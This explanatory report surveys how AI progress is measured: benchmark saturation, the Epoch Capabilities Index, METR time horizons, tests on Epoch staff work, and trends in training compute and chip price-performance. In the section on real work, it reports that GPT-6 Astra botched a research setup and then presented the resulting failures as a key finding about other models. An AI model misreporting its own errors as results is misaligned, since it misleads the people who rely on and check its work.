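People usually compile lists of milestones after the results are known, and the lists rarely include failures because laboratories seldom announce them. Suppose researchers work on 100 unrelated tasks and have a 3% chance of solving each one each year. They would solve about 26 within ten years. A chart of those 26 would look like a steady advance, even though the other 74 tasks remained unsolved and solving one task never helped with another.

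A list fixed in advance, like the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, avoids this problem. Levermore counted 10 of those tasks as done, and someone who saw only those 10 would not know about the other 22.

Laboratories also put more effort into tasks that look solvable soon. DeepMind, for example, put an unusually large team on Go just as neural networks were starting to help. The date of a milestone therefore depends partly on when someone decided to try. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies had targeted both areas, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had too little early data to rule one out. Progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder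 to check.

### How quickly tests saturate

Even a well-chosen test doesn't stay useful for long. The ImageNet contest lasted eight years, but Epoch AI says that benchmarks now tend to saturate within one to three years. Three benchmarks from the 2025 forecasting survey fit that range. SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and OSWorld all came out in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the best scores on them were between 73% and 82%.

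Once models get nearly everything right on a test, researchers move to a harder one, where scores start low again. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that no single test can cover the whole period. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. OpenAI's later o1 and o3 models would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

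### Joining tests through shared models

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, borrowed a solution from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Their method gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

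A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. The log-odds of the score equal slope × (ability − difficulty). This is the same log-odds scale used for the ImageNet results, with an adjustment for each test.

In an invented example of joining results from two tests, model A has a score only on the old test, model D has one only on the new test, and models B and C have scores on both.

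| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 73% | – 12% – | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | – | 88% | 3 |

1. The scale needs a starting point, so we give the old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The abilities of A, B and C are then the log-odds of their old scores: 0, 1 and 2.
2. On the new test, B's log-odds are −2 and C's are 0. One extra unit of ability adds 2 to the log-odds, so the new test's slope is 2. C scores exactly 50%, so its difficulty is 2.
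3. D's log-odds on the new test are 2. Solving 2 = 2 × (ability − 2) gives D an ability of 3.

We can now compare A with D, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that D would score 95% on the old test and A only 2% on the new one. The comparison and these predictions are possible only because B and C took both tests, which connects the two sets of scores.

Real scores don't fit so neatly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the values that best fit all of them together. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left release dates and training compute out of the calculation, so the method did not assume that models improve over time. The abilities of the best models still rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

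### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new scores arrive. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculated this from the record-setting models up to June 2026. The rate was 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

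These rates help explain why some benchmarks saturate much sooner than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The two have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

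Reasoning models may not explain the whole acceleration. In Epoch AI's data, the best non-reasoning models gained 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 8.8 points in less than ten months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The second rate is about 11 points a year, much closer to that of the reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the slow start could be partly an error. But Ho and colleagues, using an earlier version of the same data, dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and estimated that the rate had nearly doubled. However, their method for finding such breaks is unreliable. When they tested it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time.

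The pace may have increased again since then. The record among reasoning models rose by about 13 points a year until October 2025 and about 18 a year from then until June 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR assessment that found Anthropic's ECI progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's earlier trend line gave about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The record is at the top of that range, but a change in method makes the comparison inexact.

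Epoch AI announced that change on 4 November, in Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new version calculates ranges of plausible values for all abilities, difficulties and slopes together, and reports the average ability with a 90% interval. This approach makes the uncertainty easier to justify and allows direct comparisons between models. The new version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

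The Bayesian version needs a rule for perfect scores because 100% has infinite log-odds. Epoch AI records these scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, recording a perfect score as 99.99% instead would correspond to an ability 11 points higher, which is most of a year's progress, though a model's other scores limit the effect.

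### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon also uses an S-curve, but it takes the difficulty of a task from people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, most of which involve software. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^slope)

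The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 2/3 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. So a model with a four-hour horizon may still fail at tasks that take a person much less than four hours. The four hours is how long people take to do the task, not how long the model works.

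Horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, according to METR's November 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Those two figures alone imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but they are hard to compare because the tasks changed.

Kinniment and colleagues also warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and METR's earlier tests show why. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the collection was nearly saturated again by March. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to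 66 hours. The collection had too few long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for them without timing anyone. Timing people is slow and expensive. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, treating those times in different ways. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would change if the error differed between short and long tasks,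 for example because METR hired stronger people for the harder ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

The curve also relies on the assumption that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart makes progress from 3 to 30 minutes look larger than it was.

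### Comparing the two scales

The ECI and the time horizon mostly agree about which models are better. Ho and colleagues found that ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, and fitted a formula to convert between them:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

The formula has been fairly accurate. GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65 in August 2025. Adding 15 months of growth at 0.55 units a year gives a horizon of about 38 hours for November 2026, compared with METR's 27 hours. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the scales were independent, because both give a lot of weight to programming.

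The formula also shows that the shape of a trend depends on the scale. If ability rises by the same amount each year, time horizon grows by the same percentage each year, so the same progress is linear on one chart and exponential on the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can settle which description is right. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature at any point on the thermometer, but we have no reason to think that an ECI point is always the same improvement in ability. We can usually trust such scales to show which of two models is better. It is harder to tell whether AI improved more this year than last year, because the answer may change with the scale.

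The trend also depends on which tests are included. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering as well as an overall one. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so an overall index with more software tests could have put it first. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a related flaw, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any new questions.

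### Benchmarks and real work

Most benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) say this is true even of tests built from paid work. They expect better scores to go with greater usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

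METR has added some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models, including newer versions of both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly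 tie on the ECI. None of the six met the employee standard on any task.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch AI would reject or send back every one of the October outputs if an employee had submitted it, and the requirements that models met may have been the easier ones. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone has to notice a mistake like this before the rest of the work is useful.

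These tests also show that a small improvement in score can make a large practical difference. Once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, Epoch AI partly automated that step in its daily work and removed the task from the test, so the average score no longer reflects that success.

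## How fast has training compute grown?

Training compute can form one series from 2012 to the present because a FLOP is the same unit for AlexNet as for GPT-4, whereas benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. The best-known extrapolation of that series dates from May 2018, when OpenAI published a chart of the training compute used for well-known AI results.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

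Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. It doubled about 18 times in a little over five years, or once every 3.4 months, which OpenAI rounded to 10× a year. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only about sixfold.

Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. Few researchers trained on GPUs before 2012. From 2012 to 2014 most of the results on the chart used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the largest used 10 to 100. Adding more chips then brought diminishing returns, until new training methods and Google's TPUs made it practical to split the work across more chips.

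OpenAI later added older results, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. Training compute doubled about every two years from then until 2012. The booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the trend, although the estimates for old systems are intended to be correct only to the order of magnitude.

OpenAI cautioned against being confident that the trend would stop soon. It thought growth could last several more years if companies had enough to gain from it. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so spending on runs had plenty of room to grow. But OpenAI also said that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last.

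OpenAI's trend did not last. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, was the largest model of its year. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that it had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Compute had therefore doubled less than once in 31 months, while OpenAI's trend implied nine doublings. If compute had grown 10× a year from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the largest run would have used about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2020, some 200 times what GPT-3 used.

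### More models, and two trends

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's trend line was based on only 15 systems. Its own dataset has 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, each of which had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, made a major advance on earlier results or was put to notable use. In this dataset, training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010. Between 2012 and 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3× a year.

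OpenAI's estimate for its own period was about right. In Sevilla and colleagues' larger dataset, training compute doubled every 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2) across the 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017. After AlphaZero, it doubled every 4.5 months. Both periods show faster growth than the whole decade, which had a doubling time of 5.7 months, because the fitted line for the later systems starts about 20 times lower than where the earlier line ends. A few very large runs had raised the end of the earlier line.

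Sevilla and colleagues preferred to describe the data as two separate trends. In their account, AlphaGo began a new class of large models in late 2015 that used about 100 times as much training compute as other models of the time. Compute for these large models doubled about every 10 months, while compute for the rest kept doubling every five to six. The researchers picked out the large models by eye, then chose a numerical threshold to match, and were not confident in the distinction.

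The two trends could not have stayed separate for long, because if training compute grows 4.3× a year for the smaller models and 2.3× for the larger ones, a hundredfold gap closes in about seven years. Separate trends fit the years after AlphaGo reasonably well, but a forecaster would still have had to decide which rate would apply once the groups merged.

### Two Go programs that bend the line

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis in the 2022 paper, which it describes as its own earlier work, with three times as many compute estimates. It also replaced the division between large and ordinary models with a simpler rule, under which a model is frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Training compute for these frontier models grew 5.3× a year between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 4.1× a year for all notable models.

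Epoch AI tested whether the trend had changed by fitting the logarithm of compute with a single straight line, a line with a bend, and two lines with a jump between them. It compared the fits using a score that penalises extra parameters, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data. For frontier models, a trend with a break around 2018 scored better than the single line in every resample. For all notable models, no alternative reliably scored better than the single line.

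The growth rate after the break depends heavily on two programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero:

| Shape fitted to frontier models | With the two Go programs | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One straight line, 2010–2024 | 5.3× a year | 5.3× a year |
| Line with a bend, after the bend | 3.3× a year | 4.2× a year |
| Two lines with a jump, after the jump | 4.4× a year | 4.8× a year |

The two programs date from 2017, near the middle of the period, so they barely change the slope of a single straight trend line. But they are far above their neighbours, so they raise the point where a bent trend line changes slope, making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. OpenAI's chart ended at this high point and Lyzhov's comparison started from it, which partly explains why one found very rapid growth and the other almost none.

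Epoch AI preferred the version of the trend that included a slowdown and excluded the Go programs, and summarised recent growth as 4–5× a year. It tentatively attributed the slowdown to hardware limits. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to build.

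### Counting the practice games

AlphaGo Zero is unusual because it had to generate its own training data by playing practice games. It ran 1,600 simulations to choose each move, and each simulation took roughly one pass through its network. Learning from a position takes about as much compute as three passes. If the program learned from each position once, playing the games took about 500 times as much compute as learning from them. AlexNet, by contrast, learned from photographs that people had already taken and labelled, and that labour isn't counted as compute.

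DeepMind was also willing to pay an unusual amount. Sevilla and colleagues gathered rough estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and GPT-3, almost three years later, cost $4.6 million. Across their dataset, compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems, but they found no consistent trend for games. Some game projects had a large company's budget, and others were much more modest.

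By December 2026, Epoch AI's table of notable models listed AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times less than OpenAI's figure. The lower figure presumably leaves out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. At that figure, AlphaGo Zero, the most famous outlier in the trend, used about a tenth as much training compute as Google's 2016 translation system (6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP) and did not set a record. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero falls to about 1,400-fold, or 4.2× a year.

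Yet early growth was fast even without the Go programs. In the same table, compute rose 14,000-fold in the four years from AlexNet to Google's translation system, or about 11× a year. OpenAI guessed part of that system's compute, but growth would still be about 8× a year at the low end of its guess. From the translation system to GPT-3, growth was only 2.8× a year. So the slowdown was probably real, though the Go programs make it look sharper and later than it was.

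### Extrapolations tested against Grok 4

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is the largest training run in Epoch AI's table, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecast for that month multiplies the starting model's compute by the growth factor raised to the number of years:

1.6 × 10²³ × 10^7.75 ≈ 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP (from AlphaGo Zero at 10× a year)

3 × 10²³ × 4^5.1 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (from GPT-3 at 4× a year)

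The table compares these forecasts, and three others from GPT-3, with the estimate for Grok 4.

| Starting point | Growth per year | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 10× | 9 × 10³⁰ | 18,000 times too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 6.9× | 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 11 times too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 5× | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 times too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4× | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 30% too low |
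| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.2× | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 times too low |

OpenAI's trend overestimates training compute by four orders of magnitude, and a rough cost estimate would have ruled it out. At 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, the figure from the earlier example of a $30,000 chip, a run of 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $7 trillion. That is seven times what OpenAI said the world spent on hardware in a year. Carey argued in 2018 that cost would eventually end the trend.

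The estimate for Grok 4 falls between the forecasts at 4× and 5× a year, and implies growth of about 4.3× a year since GPT-3. But Epoch AI published those rates in 2024, when it already had data for most of the period. Using only data from before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates give forecasts for July 2025 that differ by a factor of 50. The Grok 4 estimate falls within that range, so a forecaster in 2020 could have got the right order of magnitude, but not a much more precise figure.

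A fairer test of the 2024 rates uses only data from after Epoch AI published them. The largest known model at that time was Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from there gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 is within that range. This is a good result, but it covers only 19 months and one model.

The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Training compute grew 5.1× a year from AlexNet to Grok 4, but 2.8× a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, using OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

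### More chips, better chips and longer runs

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5× a year since 2020. An undated summary of its findings from earlier in the year gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 among three sources, using the ten largest models of their time:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
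| --- | --- | --- |
| More chips | 1.69× | about 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | about 27% |

These three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. They differ because developers disclose different details for different models, so each row covers a different set. For models where all three numbers are known, the product grew 4.3× a year. Developers may also have kept their chips busier. Utilisation rose about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, and Epoch AI left it out of the calculation.

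Comparing AlexNet with GPT-4 shows how much these factors had grown by 2023. AlexNet trained on two chips for five to six days. GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 article from the AI news site Transformer. The number of chips therefore rose about 12,500-fold and the length of the run about 17-fold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 45 million times as much training compute as AlexNet, which implies a roughly 200-fold improvement in each chip. Its estimate for GPT-4 relies on similar secondhand reports, so this breakdown is only as reliable as those reports.

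The split since 2018 doesn't apply exactly to the newer figure of 5× a year, which covers only language models and starts in 2020. For these models, Epoch AI found that training runs had lengthened by 1.4× a year. The remaining 3.6× would have to come from more chips, faster chips and better utilisation. Longer runs are the easiest of these sources to exhaust. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months in 2027, after which waiting for better chips and methods would make more sense than training for longer.

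### The missing runs

A September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after the model's release. If compute had kept growing 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3, the largest run by then would have used between 1.9 × 10²⁷ and 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 4 to 15 times as much as Grok 4 used.

Companies had the hardware to train something larger. The largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Twenty such runs come to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that data centre could have matched Grok 4's training compute in five or six weeks. Lee expected another data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026.

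Chips that a company uses for one training run aren't available for other work. In the Transformer article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI would have had to commit about half of its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. He called growth of 10× a year in computing capacity unrealistic and 5× ambitious. Some people have suggested that xAI already reached 10²⁷, but the article describes this as doubtful because other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

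Someone may also have trained a larger model without publishing the details. In 2025 Epoch AI listed several leading models for which it could not give a compute figure, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, though it judged that each had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. When developers don't disclose compute, Epoch AI's main substitute is to infer it from benchmark scores. These estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which now include most leading models, because they also raise their scores by computing for longer before they answer.

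Even the estimates it publishes can change a lot. The 2025 list put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the later table puts it at 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much. The estimate for Grok 3 fell from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶. These changes would hardly affect a ten-year trend, but they matter for judging whether growth has slowed in the last two years.

The later table also ends with a model from September 2025, though the copy dates from December 2026. It lists only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Epoch AI had extrapolated to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The table leaves out any model without a compute estimate, so most of the missing models may well exist.

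The figure of 5× a year since 2020 probably has the same gap. Epoch AI reports on its November dashboard that compute among the top five language models has grown by a factor of about 10,000. That much growth takes 5.7 years at 5× a year, so a trend starting in early 2020 would extend only to late 2025. If Grok 4 was still the largest training run of any kind in September 2026, growth since GPT-3 had averaged 3.2× a year. One undisclosed run of 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would raise that average to 5×.

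## How fast is AI hardware getting cheaper?

A company can train a larger model by spending more money or by buying hardware that does more for each dollar. People often credit Moore's law for better hardware, but they use that name for three different trends:

- Transistor density is the number of transistors in a given area of silicon. It is the closest of the three to the original law.
- Speed per chip is the number of operations that one chip performs each second. For ordinary processors running a single task, it grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018, according to Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*. For AI chips it has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).
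- Operations per dollar, or price-performance, is speed per chip divided by the chip's price.

Performance per dollar matters most for a training budget, and it can grow much more slowly than speed. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 200 times as fast as the P100 from 2016. It also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so Epoch AI puts the gain per dollar at about 37-fold. Some of the gain in speed comes from using more silicon, because GPUs in the GB300's Blackwell generation each join two large pieces of silicon in one package.

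### The long record

Carey's 2018 article on compute trends uses two very different rates from AI Impacts. Operations per dollar had risen tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century, but a tenfold rise took 10 to 16 years in the 2010s. AI Impacts based the slower rate on chips' theoretical speeds, and a separate set of price data showed a similar rate of tenfold every 12 years. Epoch AI has since published rates for the period since the early 2010s and for 2023 to 2025.

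| Estimate | Time for a tenfold gain | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, quarter-century to about 2017 | 4 years | 1.78× | 316× |
| AI Impacts, about 2011–2017 | 10–16 years | 1.15–1.26× | 4–10× |
| Epoch AI, since the early 2010s | about 8 years | 1.32× | 16× |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | about 6 years | 1.49× | 54× |

The pace has probably changed over time, but these estimates also measure different things.

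One difference is the number format. AI Impacts counted 32-bit operations, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts Epoch AI's data. A fixed format makes old and new chips comparable, but developers now mostly train in less precise formats that run faster, and a 32-bit series misses that gain. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates from limited data that 16-bit arithmetic on a chip's specialised units is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In its newest series, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

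Epoch AI's series also measure price differently. One divides the release price of an eight-GPU server by eight, which includes the cost of the server and the links between chips. The newest covers the chip alone, using an estimate of what buyers paid when it began shipping in volume. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as the GB300, but some of that advantage exists only because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that future cost figures will reflect what all customers pay. The TPU's measured price-performance could then fall even if the chip stays the same.

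The estimates also cover different chips. AI Impacts looked at the cheapest computing available, while Epoch AI's newest series averages over everything companies bought.

These choices matter even when comparing the same two chips. In Epoch AI's overview, Nvidia's H100 from 2022 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. The newest series implies about 13 times, even though it adjusts for inflation and uses a lower price for the H100, which should both make the gain larger. The overview's figure is probably higher because it compares the H100's 8-bit operations with the P100's 16-bit ones, which doubles the apparent gain.

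### Flat until mid-2024, then Blackwell

Epoch AI's newest series divides the combined computing speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. It covers 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the fitted trend in computing speed per dollar is growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means doubling every 1.7 years.

Growth was very uneven. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's sales figures, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

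| Quarter | Share of spending on Blackwell chips | Average performance per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mid-2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Mid-2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 79% | 2.33 |

Price-performance rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Extending the 6% trend from mid-2024 would have given a score of about 1.07 by late 2025, less than half the actual figure. The 49% rate averages a slow period and a fast one, so it depends heavily on where the series starts and ends. Calculated from only the first and last quarters, growth is 40% a year.

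Individual chips got cheaper much more slowly than the average. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, that is an improvement of only about 8% a year, so most of the gain came from new generations of chips.

Politics can also affect the average. Nvidia sold the H20, a slower chip, in China because of US export controls. It delivered about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100. Without it, the average for late 2024 would have been about 9% higher.

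### Gains that can't be repeated

AI calculations have gone from using 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones. Each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 give about an eightfold gain. Only two more are possible before each number is a single bit, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink numbers further. This limit won't directly slow growth in Epoch's newest series, which counts bits, so a halving that only doubles speed doesn't raise it. But the limit will slow growth in raw operations per dollar, and estimates of training compute use raw operations.

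Specialised matrix units gave another large gain. Most of the computation in neural networks is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). An ordinary processor uses much of its silicon and energy to manage instructions, while a matrix unit carries out a whole block of multiplications and additions with one instruction. Peake reports that Google's first TPU ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor and was 80 times as energy-efficient. The roughly tenfold gain from switching from 32-bit to specialised 16-bit arithmetic probably combines a gain of about twofold from using fewer bits per number with about fivefold from the specialised units. The gain from introducing these units can't be repeated, though engineers can keep improving them.

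Manufacturers can keep packing transistors more densely, but each step gets harder as transistor features approach the size of atoms. They can also make chips larger or join several in one package. That raises the speed of each chip or package, but it improves price-performance only if the price rises by a smaller percentage than the speed.

### Scarce memory and rising prices

The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory packaged beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of his 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, and a similar share of the most advanced packaging. AI companies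 therefore can't get much more of either by outbidding other industries, and new factories take years to build.

Shortages continued in 2026. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint and warns that rising costs could price out researchers. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. When chips are scarce, chip makers can keep more of the gain from each improvement as profit instead of passing it on to buyers.

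The 49% figure excludes this year's price changes because the series ends in 2025. The series also has only one price per chip, except for the H100, so it would miss price increases after a chip's launch. The effect of these gaps might be modest. If scarcity raised all chip prices by 20%, that would cancel about five and a half months of progress at 49% a year.

Buyers also pay for servers, networks, buildings and electricity. Electricity has little effect on the trend because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at similar rates, so a dollar's worth of chips still draws roughly the same amount of power.

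### Growth in training cost

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a training run grows 3.5× a year, or tenfold every 22 months. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

Dividing the 5× growth in compute by 1.49 gives a similar figure, 3.4×, but the two trends cover different periods. Using the slower rate of 1.32× a year, which covers all years since 2020, gives cost growth of 3.8×. Combining the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth, 4× to 6×, with those for price-performance gives a range of 2.4× to 4.4×. The units also differ, since the compute figure counts operations and the chip figure counts bits. If developers moved to numbers with fewer bits during these years, operations per dollar rose faster than 1.49× and costs rose more slowly than the 3.4× calculated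 above.

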